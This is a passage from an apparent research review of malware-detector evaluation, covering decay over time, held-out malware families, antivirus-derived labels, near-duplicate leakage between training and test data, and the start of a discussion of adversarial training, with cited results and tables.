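Their second finding, a problem that is harder to fix, is that detectors can score differently on two collections of Android apps that both satisfy the three TESSERACT constraints and cover the same years. Drebin's mean AUT is 0.88 on the APIGraph collection but 0.72 on the TESSERACT collection, and the other detectors also do better on APIGraph. The makers of the two collections chose their apps differently. APIGraph counts an app as malicious only if 15 antivirus products flag it, which may leave out malware that is difficult to recognise. Its benign apps come almost entirely from Google Play, and most of its malware comes from VirusShare, a repository of malicious files.

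To measure the effect of such a difference in sources, Chow and colleagues built small data sets with benign apps from one group of app markets and malware from another. Drebin's F1 was 0.90. It fell to 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test set, so that malware came from the markets that had supplied the benign apps. When both classes came from Google Play in training and test, F1 was 0.78. Drebin had evidently learned to recognise the market. A test on later apps from the same sources would not have revealed this, because the shortcut works as long as the sources stay the same.

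The dates used in these tests can also be unreliable. The TESSERACT collection orders apps by the date their code was last modified, which attackers can change and newer Android development tools remove. Kan and colleagues compared this date with VirusTotal's first-seen date for about 25,000 apps and found that they always matched. But attackers also republish old malware. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the collection from the apps available in 2019 and again from those available in 2025, using the same modification dates. In the 2025 version, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app appeared in its market, since that is when users and antivirus products first face it.

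Chow and colleagues followed their own advice and assembled a new collection of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, with 10% malware. Their best detector reached an average AUT of 0.46, and Drebin reached 0.43. They give no random-split score for these apps, and they counted an app as malicious if as few as two antivirus products flagged it, so the low scores may partly reflect harder or more doubtful samples. The results do show that detectors also perform poorly under realistic conditions on apps newer than those from 2014 to 2018.

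### Twelve years of Android malware

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest test of this kind, using just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. It trained four common types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year as a baseline test. LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, got most of the best results. Its F1 score was 0.97 on the two held-out months, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

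The miss rate is a safer measure here than F1, because the share of malware in LAMDA varies from year to year. The miss rate rose from under 2% on the held-out months to 51% in 2016 and 2017, and to 64% from 2018 on. The false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Haque and colleagues suggest that benign apps changed less than malicious ones. An operator would therefore see little sign that the detector was missing most new malware, because it would raise no more false alarms than before.

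F1 varied widely between years, which the averages don't show. It dropped sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. A researcher who trained on the same data but tested only on samples from 2021 would have found much less decay than one who tested on samples from 2017 or 2024.

The size of the fall also depends on the collection. Haque and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on APIGraph, training on samples from 2012. LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 in 2013 to 0.67 in 2014 and was 0.68 over the next four years. That is a loss of 18 points, compared with 50 on LAMDA. The smaller loss fits the finding by Chow and colleagues that APIGraph is the easier collection. LAMDA's baseline is also slightly inflated, because the held-out month, December 2013, lies in the middle of the training period.

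### Windows programs and PDF files

Detectors decayed less outside Android. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on three months of Windows programs from the EMBER collection and tested it on the following 21 months, where the AUT of F1 was 0.80. Most of the decline came at the start of 2018. EMBER's makers had deliberately put more evasive malware into the 2018 data, so some of the decline reflects harder samples rather than the passage of time. For PDF files, Kan and colleagues trained on four weeks of data from 2012 and tested on the next ten weeks, where the AUT was 0.97.

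They suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that the PDF format is stable. Ten weeks may also be too short for much change to appear. The comparison is imprecise because malware makes up about 37% of the Windows files and 7% of the PDFs, and F1 depends on that share. The labels also differ. A Windows program counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, so other products already recognised most of the Windows malware in the test.

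A few months also made little difference in a more recent collection, made up mostly of Windows programs. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on 52 weeks of files in six formats and tested it on the following 12 weeks. Its AUC was 0.997. On Android apps, the weakest of the six formats, it was 0.973. Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features withstand small changes over time. They give no random-split score, but a shuffled test could hardly have produced a much higher AUC. They removed near-duplicates only within each week, so some test files may be close copies of training files.

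Their data also show that malware can be hard to detect without being new. They set aside 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. These files came from all 64 weeks, so most were from the same period as the training data. The detector separated them from the benign test files with an AUC of 0.954, which means a benign file was about 15 times as likely to score higher than a malicious one as in the ordinary test. For this detector, evading antivirus products mattered far more than being up to 12 weeks newer than the training data.

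### Old families that change

The formula for the deployed miss rate in the previous section has separate terms for known and new families. A time-ordered test combines the two, and a detector can do worse on both. To isolate change within known families, researchers have to keep the list of families fixed and vary only the dates.

Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues (2022), in *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset*, compared a random split with a split by date, using 48,976 samples from ten families of Windows malware. They trained one model to name each sample's family from static features, which are properties of a file that can be read without running it. Its accuracy was well above 95% on the random split, but about 63% when they trained it on samples from before August 2019 and tested it on later ones.

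Two families account for much of the loss. The model correctly named only 2.4% of later Emotet samples and 36% of later Qakbot samples, but 99.7% of later Swisyn samples. A second model also used records of what each sample did when it ran, such as the files it opened and the system functions it called. It was 94.5% accurate on the same later samples, with 87% for Emotet and 99% for Qakbot. The files in these two families had changed greatly in appearance but still behaved in recognisable ways, so how much accuracy a detector loses depends on which features it uses.

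*AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger fall on Android. Its collection has 8,172 malicious apps from 187 families, with family names taken from security analysts' technical reports instead of antivirus labels. In random five-fold tests, two models, AndMFC and Meta-MAMC, identified the right family for about 97% of apps. Bai and colleagues then split the data at 2020, 2021 and 2022, keeping only families with samples on both sides of the date. AndMFC's accuracy fell to 12%, 18% and 30%, and Meta-MAMC's fell to 3%, 3% and 76%.

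These numbers overstate the effect of time because the time-ordered tests also used smaller training sets, with 565 to 1,245 apps compared with more than 6,000 for the random tests. When Bai and colleagues trained on all earlier apps, up to 5,728 of them, accuracy on the same later samples was still between 8% and 33%. But the additional apps belonged to other families, so they added more possible labels without adding examples of the families in the test. In the 2020 test, AndMFC had an accuracy of 12% but an average F1 per family of 0.43, which suggests that it failed mostly on a few large families and did better on many small ones.

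Naming a malware family is also a stricter task than detecting malware. The model in the test by Bošanský and colleagues labeled more than half of the later Emotet samples as Trickbot, and more than half of the Qakbot samples as Emotet. All three are malware, so a detector that only had to flag malware could have been right about all of these files. The two studies show that known families can change enough to defeat a model that scored above 95% on a random split, but not how many of the later samples a detector would have missed.

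Not every malware family changes much over time, either. In LAMDA, Haque and colleagues found only ten families with samples in every year they covered up to 2024. The features of most, such as airpush and plankton, stayed fairly stable, while those of a few, including umpay and fakeapp, fluctuated strongly.

New malware families probably explain much of the remaining decay. Chow and colleagues found that the share of test malware from families already present in 2014 falls steadily over the next four years in the TESSERACT collection. That share has no clear trend in APIGraph, where the same detectors score higher. This is only a correlation, and the two collections differ in other ways.

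Joyce and colleagues tested the effect more directly with the 75 malware families that appear only in the last 12 weeks of their data. The area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, was 0.997 for the full test set and 0.899 for the new families. They conclude that their detector detects new versions of known families well and new families clearly less well. The two figures are not directly comparable, because half of the files in the full test set are malicious, while the test on new families has 112 benign files for every malicious one. That mix would lower precision even if the new families were as easy to detect as the old ones.

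## How well do malware detectors recognise families they were not trained on?

A detector trained without any samples of a malware family may catch nearly all of that family or almost none of it. Family-disjoint splits measure this, but they are only as reliable as the labels that assign each file to a family.

### Where family names come from

*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines a malware family as a collection of malicious files from the same source code. Files in one family can look very different, because malware authors keep revising the code and use tools that disguise each copy. An analyst may need hours or days to examine a single file, so for large collections researchers take the family names from the verdicts of antivirus products.

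The products often disagree. In an invented example from the ClarAVy study, one product calls a file "Trojan.Win32.Andromeda.xyz", another calls it "Win32/Gamarue.1234", and a third reports only that it is malware. Andromeda and Gamarue are two names for the same family. *MalDICT* (2023) describes how AVClass, an influential labelling tool, reduces such a list to one name. AVClass removes duplicate verdicts, splits the rest into words, and discards words that are not family names, such as "Trojan". It then replaces known aliases with a single name and picks the most common name that remains.

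Joyce, Everett and colleagues tested AVClass on two collections whose family names do not come from antivirus products. With its default settings, AVClass named the right family for 51% of the files in the first and 44% in the second. Their own tool, ClarAVy, which also estimates how reliable each antivirus product is, was right for 64% and 57%. For 19% of the files in the first collection, no product had given the correct name, so no method of combining the products' verdicts could have found it. The second collection has 2,755 families among 9,847 files, so rare families count heavily in its results, and both tools may do better on large families. ClarAVy supplied the family names for Joyce and colleagues' EMBER2024 collection.

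### How labels hide leakage

A labelling error causes leakage in a family-disjoint split when it puts related files on opposite sides. If a tool labels Andromeda and Gamarue as separate families when they are two names for the same one, a researcher can train a detector on one and test it on the other, so the test family is one the detector has already seen. Giving two unrelated families the same name causes no leakage, because both stay on the same side of the split.

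Even when family names are correct, splitting by name can put related malware in both the training and test sets. ClarAVy wrongly labelled 168 files as Zeus, but 133 of them came from Citadel, Gameover Zeus and five other families built on Zeus's source code. Analysts named these families separately because they had diverged from the original. A researcher who used the correct names could train on Citadel and test on Gameover Zeus, although the two share an ancestor. ClarAVy's mistake would have kept these files together, producing a stricter split. The risk also arises when researchers train on one collection and test on another. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) notes that some lineages in MalImg, a Windows collection, appear under different names in a second collection, MalNet.

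Researchers can rely less on malware family names by comparing the files themselves. For *Learning the Language of NVMe Streams for Ransomware Detection*, Bringoltz, Halperin and colleagues (2025) collected 137 variants of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Before holding any out, they grouped the variants by a fingerprint that is similar for similar files. This left 47 independent types, 29 of which had only one variant.

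Antivirus verdicts also affect which families enter a test. Bai and colleagues found that, on average, 43 antivirus products flagged each sample of the Android family Cookiethief, compared with 13 for RelayNFC. Some samples of a third family, Gigabud, evaded every product. Collections that require detections by several products leave such samples out, so held-out tests tend to use families that antivirus products already recognise.

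### Training on one family at a time

Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, measured how well detection transfers between 184 families of Windows malware. They took the malware from VirusShare and the family names from AVClass. They kept the most frequent families and used 8,000 samples from each for training and 2,000 for testing. The benign files came from the 2018 version of EMBER.

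Researchers trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on one malware family and an equal number of benign files. They then measured its detection rate on each of the 184 families, and repeated the experiment with every family as the training family. The resulting matrix has a row for each training family and a column for each test family. The diagonal contains the scores for held-out samples of the training family. The other 33,672 cells show how well a detector trained on one family recognises a different one.

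Transfer between families was very uneven. Training on some families helped detect most others, while training on some helped with hardly any. Some families were also easy to detect after training on most others, and some were hard to detect after training on almost any other family.

Patel and colleagues repeated the experiment with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. This detector used EMBER's features, which describe properties of a file such as its headers and the text it contains, instead of raw bytes. The pattern was nearly identical, so the unevenness seems to come mainly from how much the families have in common, and much less from the type of detector.

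### Easy, medium and hard splits

Security companies test detectors on tens of millions of files, because a 0.1% change in accuracy matters when a product runs on hundreds of millions of machines. Academic collections are often too small to reveal such differences between detectors. A harder test can make the differences larger, so Patel and colleagues used the matrix to build family-disjoint splits of a chosen difficulty.

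Their search starts from a target detection rate, which is 0.9 for easy splits, 0.5 for medium and 0.25 for hard. It proceeds as follows:

1. List every cell of the matrix within 0.05 of the target.
2. Pick one of these cells at random, which gives a training family and a test family.
3. Keep the pair only if the new training family is also close to the target on every test family chosen so far, and every earlier training family is close to the target on the new test family.
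4. Repeat until there are ten training families and ten test families. If the search gets stuck, widen the tolerance by 0.05 and continue.

A MalConv detector trained on any one of the ten training families in a finished hard split would detect roughly a quarter of the samples from each of the ten test families.

Patel and colleagues made ten splits at each level of difficulty, each with 160,000 training files and 40,000 test files, half of them malicious. They trained four detectors on all ten training families together. MalConv GCT is an extended version of MalConv, and the byte n-gram detector checks for particular six-byte sequences. The table gives the scores in per cent.

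| Detector | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.64 | 99.08 | 90.80 | 72.80 |
| Byte n-grams | 94.87 | 79.48 | 66.06 | 58.52 |
| MalConv GCT | 93.29 | 83.43 | 61.51 | 33.49 |
| MalConv | 91.14 | 85.88 | 63.81 | 44.73 |

The scores on the new splits are probably detection rates, although Patel and colleagues call them accuracy. A detector that called every file benign would be 50% accurate on these balanced test sets. To be 33.49% accurate, MalConv GCT would have to flag at least 33% of the benign files, even if it missed every malicious one. Patel and colleagues' training curves for the same detector also show detection rates.

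On either reading, XGBoost's error rises from 0.36% on the ordinary split to 27.2% on the hard splits, about 75 times as high. How hard a family-disjoint test is depends mostly on which families are used for training and which for testing. Having only ten training families can't fully explain the rise, because the easy splits also have ten and XGBoost lost just over half a percentage point on them. The smaller amount of data is not the cause either, since Patel and colleagues report that all four detectors score at least 90% on a random split of the same size.

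Scores on the ordinary split are also a poor guide to which detector to choose. MalConv GCT beats MalConv by two points on that split but does worse on new families at all three levels, including by 11 points on the hard splits.

The hard splits do not show how much a detector's score typically drops on a new family. Patel and colleagues deliberately searched for families with poor transfer between them, which made a large drop likely. The search also most disadvantages detectors similar to the one that supplied the matrix. Between the ordinary and hard splits, MalConv GCT lost 60 points and MalConv 46, while the byte n-gram detector lost 36 and XGBoost 27. Patel and colleagues used a weaker model with different features for the search to avoid tailoring the test against a stronger detector such as XGBoost.

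### Ten families with almost no transfer

Patel and colleagues also tried a simpler way to make a hard benchmark. They picked the ten families with the lowest average transfer to other families and trained MalConv on all ten. It detected nearly 100% of the samples from those families and almost none from the other 174. A developer who tested this detector only on held-out samples from the ten training families would have thought it nearly perfect.

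According to Patel and colleagues, these families are so distinctive that the network learned to recognise each one and treated everything else as benign. The jailbreak detector that recognised five templates by their fixed text would fail in the same way.

Choosing the families with the highest average transfer worked much better, but it did not make detection reliable. When trained on the best five, MalConv caught about 70% of malware on average, but its detection rate varied greatly between families. Patel and colleagues then added more families in order of their average transfer. As the number of training families grew from five to 35, the average detection rate over all 184 families fluctuated between 71% and 81%. That average includes the training families, so the rate on new families was lower.

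The 30 additional families brought 240,000 more malicious training samples. They may have added little because families with high average transfer tend to help detectors recognise the same unseen families. A set of families chosen to complement each other might do better, but Patel and colleagues did not test one.

### Held-out families that nobody chose for difficulty

To get a more typical result, researchers have to hold out families without first checking how hard they are to detect. Akdeniz, Yesilkaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *VOLTRON* with 28,294 malicious Android apps from 218 families. They trained their detector on 164 families and tested it on the other 54. The detector, also called VOLTRON, represents each app as a graph of its calls to sensitive system functions. It flags an app if its graph is not similar enough to those of 30 benign apps.

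VOLTRON caught 95.2% of the malware from new families, with a false positive rate of 2.7%. MaMaDroid, the older detector whose decay over time Kan and colleagues measured, caught 89.1% at a similar false positive rate. But VOLTRON missed every sample from seven of the 54 families, which barely affects the average because these families have only a few samples each. Akdeniz and colleagues point out that four of the seven are borderline cases, such as PDAspy, a commercial monitoring app that parents can use legitimately.

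They then divided the families into five parts and held out each part in turn. VOLTRON's detection rate ranged from 65.9% to 94.4% and averaged 85%. MaMaDroid's ranged from 47.8% to 91.2%. The 95.2% from the first test is higher than VOLTRON's result on any of the five parts, so a single family-disjoint split can give a high result by chance, just as a single split by date can.

Both detectors did worst on a part that consists entirely of one adware family, Airpush/StopSMS. Akdeniz and colleagues had balanced the parts by number of apps, and this family was large enough to fill one alone. Adware shows unwanted advertisements and often does nothing worse, which may explain why the detectors struggled with it. The lowest score therefore applies to one unusual family, although that family makes up about a fifth of the malware. Akdeniz and colleagues compare the two detectors only on new families,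 so their figures don't show how much worse either detector did than it would on a random split.

A family-disjoint split also leaves the benign samples in the test largely unchanged, so it cannot show whether false positives rise on newer software. When Akdeniz and colleagues tested VOLTRON on apps from 2021 and 2022, which were newer than its training data, it still caught 85% of the malware, but its false positive rate rose to 20%.

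*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) simulates the early days of a Windows malware campaign, when defenders have only a few samples. It uses 57 families with at least 100 samples each. For each family in turn, Rullo trained MalConv on five samples from that family and all the training samples from the other 56, and tested it on the family's ten most recent samples.

MalConv caught all ten samples from 34 of the families and missed between one and nine from each of the other 23. Overall, it missed 10.5% of the samples, or about 60 of 570, which is about a quarter of the samples from those 23 families. It would probably have done worse with no training samples from the family at all. But it might have missed some of the 60 even with full training data, so the scarcity of training samples may not account for all the misses. If the samples are independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on a family's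 miss rate is 26% even when MalConv caught all ten.

The ransomware study by Bringoltz and colleagues isolates the effect of unfamiliar malware better, because it tests the same detectors on familiar and unfamiliar types. The detectors look for ransomware in the commands a computer sends to its storage drive. The researchers divided the ransomware into three groups. In each of three rounds, they trained the detectors on half of the samples from two groups, then tested them on the other half and on the third group. The benign data stayed the same.

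Every detector missed significantly more malicious traffic when the ransomware was unfamiliar, and the ransomware wrote significantly more data before the first alarm. Even so, the two new detectors that Bringoltz and colleagues built did better on unfamiliar ransomware than the older detectors did on familiar ransomware.

Other ransomware studies find that results depend on the family and on how much activity the detector can observe. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) treated each of 16 families as new and found that detection rates varied substantially between them. In *SHIELD* (2025), a detector that monitors file-system activity averaged 76% accuracy on ten new families when it judged the shortest stretches of activity, and did better on longer ones. But waiting for more activity gives ransomware more time to encrypt files.

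Some of these tests are very small. *DEFEAT* (2026) acknowledges that its main split allows samples from the same ransomware family to appear in both training and test data, and adds a test on 24 new families. That test has 49 samples, about two per family, so it gives little evidence about any single family.

### How common are new families among later samples?

The practical harm from missing new families depends on how much malware comes from them. *PhantomCall* (2026) gives figures for a Windows detector trained on malware from 2024 and tested on two sets of 1,000 samples from 2025. All the samples came from MalwareBazaar, a malware-sharing service, which also supplied the family names.

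| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Named families | 66 | 65 |
| Families already in the training data | 49 (74%) | 47 (72%) |
| Labelled samples from those families | 97.1% | 95.0% |

About a quarter of the families were new, but they made up only 3% to 5% of the labelled samples. Known families averaged about 17 samples each, and new ones about two.

The true share of samples from new families may be higher, because the percentages leave out the 14% of samples without a family name. If all of those came from new families, the share would be 17% in the first test set and 19% in the second. The test sets contain only files that the detector had already flagged, so they could not include a new family that it missed completely. They also exclude packed files, whose code is compressed or encrypted.

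The EMBER2024 estimate is even lower, at 0.9% over 12 weeks. Both collections suggest that most malware circulating over a year or less belongs to already known families.

If 5% of malware comes from new families and a detector misses 27.2% of that 5% (XGBoost's error rate on the hard splits), those misses add 1.4 percentage points to the deployed miss rate. If the score gave each family equal weight instead, new families would account for 26% of the weight in the first test set and 28% in the second.

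## How much of a test score comes from near-copies of training samples?

In two experiments on Android malware, between a tenth and three quarters of the test apps had features identical or almost identical to those of a training app. When researchers removed these apps from the test, most scores fell, by from a point or two to more than 30 points, and in one experiment the ranking of two detectors reversed. Splitting the data by date does not prevent this overlap, because attackers and ordinary developers keep releasing programs that barely differ from earlier ones.

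### How different programs become the same input

A malware detector classifies a program from a representation of it, such as a list of features, a graph or an image, and every representation omits something. Drebin's features, for example, cover permissions and function calls but not an app's icon. Two apps that differ only in what the representation omits are the same input to the detector. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a detector that has memorised the first will give the second the same label. A near-duplicate is a test example whose representation is identical or almost identical to a training example's.

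*The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2024) describes a paper-folding app and a Barcelona radio app that had the same values for all 2,970 features. No antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged the first, and 9 of 64 flagged the second. Both apps were built with the same commercial framework, so their program code was much the same. They differed mainly in their HTML pages, which the features don't cover. A detector that uses only these features must give both apps the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong if the labels are right. Liu and colleagues note that the flags may be false alarms.

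New versions and translations of an app can also produce near-duplicates. So can repackaging, in which someone redistributes the same malware with a different icon or background. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) represented each of 100,000 apps from the MalNet collection as a graph of which functions call which others, and found that about 51% were duplicates.

Collectors usually remove repeated files by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's bytes. Changing one byte changes the hash, so this misses repackaged copies. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) went further and kept only the latest version of each app. Even then, a deliberately naive classifier that used only the names of an app's code packages did about as well as six leading detectors. Package names don't show what the code does, so a high score on these data is weak evidence that a detector recognises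 malicious behaviour.

### Duplicates in the Drebin data set

The best-known case is a collection of 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, which the makers of the Drebin detector released in 2014. Tegegn and Rubin reviewed 158 papers that propose Android malware detectors and found that 37% had used it. *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) compared the apps' sequences of low-level instructions and found that almost half were exact copies of others. *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that 40% of the apps shared their entire code file with another app in the collection, and that the share was 82% in one family, FakeInstaller.

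Zhao and colleagues also found that the copies raised scores only slightly. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on 3,559 malicious apps with no shared code files and an equal number of benign apps, then on a random selection of the same size with copies left in. A Drebin-style detector had an F1 of 0.957 without the copies and 0.968 with them. Across three collections, the difference was always below 1.32 points.

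This comparison probably understates the effect, because both sets contained near-duplicates. After shared code files were removed, 27% of the malicious apps still had duplicated feature vectors, compared with 57% in the uncleaned selection. The scores were also so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference.

### Two date-ordered tests without the near-duplicates

Liu and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in two experiments that train on older apps, test on later ones and use a realistic share of malware. The first tests a method that Chen, Ding and Wagner published in 2023. A neural network first trains on one year of apps. Each month, the software selects the apps whose classification is least certain, analysts label them, and the network trains on them before the next month's test.

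Liu and colleagues counted a test app as leaked if its feature vector was identical to that of any app in the training data at that point. Each detector selects different apps for labelling, so each has its own set of leaked apps. To test all detectors on the same data, the researchers removed every test app that was leaked for at least one detector. This removed about 10% to 40% of each month's apps in the APIGraph collection, which covers 2012 to 2018, and about 10% to 30% in a collection from 2019 to 2021 drawn from the AndroZoo archive.

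Removing apps can change the share of malware in the test, and F1 depends on that share. Liu and colleagues therefore added a measure that does not:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

With 50 newly labelled apps a month, the network's balanced accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.2% on APIGraph and from 84.8% to 71.9% on AndroZoo. Its miss rate on AndroZoo rose from 30% to 56%. The method still beat the best older one, but its lead on AndroZoo shrank from 9.4 points to 0.9. With 400 labelled apps a month, the lead shrank from 5.0 points to 3.3.

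The second experiment, which was their own, compares a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that processes a graph of the possible paths through an app's code. The apps come from Google Play between 2018 and 2021, and 6% are malicious. Each of the eight successive tests uses 8,000 apps.

For the forest, a leaked app was again one with an identical feature vector. No efficient method is known for checking whether two large code graphs are the same, so for the network Liu and colleagues compared embeddings, the lists of numbers the network produces to summarize each graph. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which equals 1 when both point in the same direction. A test app counted as leaked if its similarity to any training app reached a threshold close to 1, such as 0.9998. They set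 the threshold separately for each test to make the two sets of leaked apps overlap as much as possible, then removed every app in either set. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Apps removed | Forest, all apps | Network, all apps | Forest, after removal | Network, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 92.1 | 90.4 | 63.6 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 53% | 94.0 | 92.3 | 65.2 | 71.3 |
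| 3 | 62% | 93.8 | 90.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| 4 | 67% | 94.2 | 89.3 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 5 | 76% | 92.8 | 90.6 | 67.3 | 79.8 |
| 6 | 57% | 88.6 | 87.5 | 57.4 | 78.1 |
| 7 | 55% | 93.6 | 89.8 | 91.6 | 89.8 |
| 8 | 66% | 92.0 | 89.2 | 57.5 | 72.3 |

The forest outscored the network on all eight complete tests, by an average of 2.7 points. With the leaked apps removed, the network did better on seven of the eight, and its average lead was 9.3 points. The forest came out ahead on the complete tests because it did better on the leaked apps, which made up more than half of every test.

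The size of the reversal is uncertain because some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Each complete test has 480 malicious apps. In the fourth test, the forest missed 11.25% of them, or 54. After the removal, its miss rate was 51.38%, which requires at least 56 misses, out of 109 apps. A single trained forest cannot miss more apps in part of a test than in all of it. Five other tests have the same problem, so the two sets of scores may come from different training runs. The removal may also have helped the network by taking out malicious apps that it would probably have misclassified, because their embeddings nearly matched those of benign training apps.

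Near-copies also become rarer as the test data get newer. Liu and colleagues compared each test set with the training data from the first test. In the first test set, 41% of the apps had the same feature vector as a training app, but in the eighth only 3% did. Having fewer near-copies could therefore explain some of the time decay that Kan and colleagues measured.

### When one feature vector decides the score

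Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024), in *R+R*, studied the same two collections as Liu and colleagues' first experiment. In the AndroZoo data for January 2021, 348 of the 385 malicious apps had the same feature vector. They trained one type of neural network five times, changing only the random starting values. Two of the networks had an F1 of about 0.94 for that month, and the other three scored below 0.25. The score depended mainly on whether the network recognised that one vector, so the effective number of malicious apps in this test was much closer to one than to 385.

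Removing duplicates changed a ranking here too, but this time it favoured XGBoost's decision trees. With duplicates, a neural network trained to place apps with the same label close together missed 35% of the malware, and XGBoost missed 49%. After Alam and colleagues removed repeated vectors from both the training and test data and retuned both detectors, the network missed 54% and XGBoost missed 52%. Readers therefore can't tell from a model's type alone whether duplicates made it look better.

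Part of this change may come from training, since Alam and colleagues also cleaned the training data. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) reports that duplicates bias training towards the largest groups of identical apps and against smaller groups.

### Malware turned into images

Some researchers turn programs into pictures and classify them with image-recognition networks. Usually, software treats each byte of a file as a shade of grey and arranges the bytes in rows. Papers on this approach commonly report 97% to 99% accuracy in identifying the malware family. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked ten collections of such images for near-duplicates. They used perceptual hashes, which are 64-bit fingerprints that come out similar for similar-looking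 images, and counted two images as near-duplicates if their hashes differed in at most four bits.

The Android collection MalNet-Tiny contains no two files with the same hash, but 14.9% of its test images were still identical to a training image in every pixel. Counting near-duplicates as well, the share was 36.2%. When Larson and Leach split the data so that no test image had a near-duplicate in the training set, a standard network's accuracy dropped from 78.7% to 70.3%.

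They repeated this with six other collections. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the seven, and the losses on the other two were not statistically significant. On Malimg, one of those two, about a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in training, but accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.1%. The network could evidently tell the Malimg families apart easily without the copies. A large share of near-duplicates is therefore a reason to check a score, but it does not show how inflated the score is.

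Larson and Leach also compared random splits with a time-ordered one, using MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware with family names from published threat reports. For the time-ordered split, they trained on samples that had appeared by January 2020 and tested on 299 from the next 16 months. Their random splits had the same number of training and test samples from each family. In the random splits, 17.4% to 18.4% of the test images had a near-duplicate in training, and accuracy was 45.4%. In the time-ordered split, 2.3% had one, and accuracy was 20.6%.

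This 25-point difference reflects both fewer near-duplicates and newer malware in the time-ordered test. The effect of near-duplicates can be roughly estimated from another random split of MOTIF. There, accuracy was about 33 points lower on images without a near-duplicate in training than on images with one, after Larson and Leach adjusted for differences between families. The share of near-duplicates differs by about 16 percentage points between the random and time-ordered splits, which would explain about 5 points of the difference (16% of 33). Removing near-duplicates from a random split lowered accuracy by more, 10.5 points, but that experiment had a larger training set and many more families. By either estimate, most of the 25 points seem to come from newer malware.

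Whether two samples are near-duplicates depends on how they are represented. When Larson and Leach represented the MOTIF files by EMBER's features, 2.2% had a near-duplicate, and removing these did not lower accuracy. When they represented the same files as images, 19.7% had one, because shared file headers and padding produce similar textures. Researchers therefore have to look for near-duplicates in the data the detector receives.

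### Should near-copies stay in the test?

A deployed detector has to classify every program, including repeats of old ones. If attackers keep redistributing the same malware, a test without copies is harder than deployment and understates the detector's performance. Liu and colleagues split the data correctly in both experiments, since all the training apps were older than the test apps. Alam and colleagues accept the argument for keeping copies when detectors are retrained every month. In those tests they remove repeats within a month but keep apps that recur in later months, because the detector needs to recognise them. Zhao and colleagues would let researchers keep duplicates if they give a convincing reason.

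Liu and colleagues reply that detecting known malware does not require machine learning. Antivirus products can recognise it more efficiently by its signature, a fixed pattern that identifies a particular malicious program, so a learned detector is most useful for malware that has no signature yet. They tested this argument by simulating a system that gives an app the majority label of any training apps it matches, and uses the learned model if it matches none. On the complete test data, this system performed better with the graph network than with the forest, and also beat the forest alone. For an operator who already uses signatures, the ranking without near-duplicates was therefore more useful.

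This reply works only if real signatures match as broadly as the simulated lookup does. A file hash would miss a repackaged app, while a looser match can flag harmless programs, as it would if it compared the paper-folding app with the radio app. Larson and Leach found the same problem in MaleX, a collection of about a million Windows programs. Of these, 17,317 belong to groups that share an identical image but include both malware and benign software. Liu and colleagues present their lookup as a way to measure the models and do not recommend it as a product design.

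### When to report both scores

When the near-duplicates in a test resemble those that a deployed detector will receive, as in a time-ordered sample of real apps, researchers should report scores with and without them. The full score estimates how much the detector will catch, and the score without near-duplicates estimates how much it adds to signature matching. Readers also need to know what share of the attacks are near-duplicates to work out the result for a different mix. If a detector misses 2% of near-duplicate attacks and 60% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 13.6% when near-duplicates make up 80% of attacks and 48.4% when they make up 20%.

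With generated attacks, the full score is much less useful, because the share of near-copies depends on the generator's settings rather than on what attackers send. It can also be unclear which attacks to remove. In the five-template jailbreak data, no two prompts are identical, but each test prompt shares its template text with about 160 training prompts. A similarity threshold that removes only almost identical prompts would keep the whole test set, while a looser one would remove all of it.

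## Does training on one method of disguising malware protect against other methods?

Training on one method of disguising malware usually protects only partly against others. When developers train a detector on malware disguised by one generator, which researchers call adversarial training, that generator's disguises succeed much less often. Protection against other generators' disguises has ranged from none to nearly as much. Adversarial training is the closest malware counterpart to training a jailbreak filter on generated prompts.

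In adversarial training, a generator alters a known program so that the current detector misclassifies it, ideally without changing what the program does. The developers add the altered program to the training data with its correct label, update the detector, and run the generator again on the new version. In symbols, they choose the detector's parameters θ to minimise the average, over training programs x with labels y, of

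½ max<sub>x′ ∈ P(x)</sub> L(x′, y, θ) + ½ L(x, y, θ).

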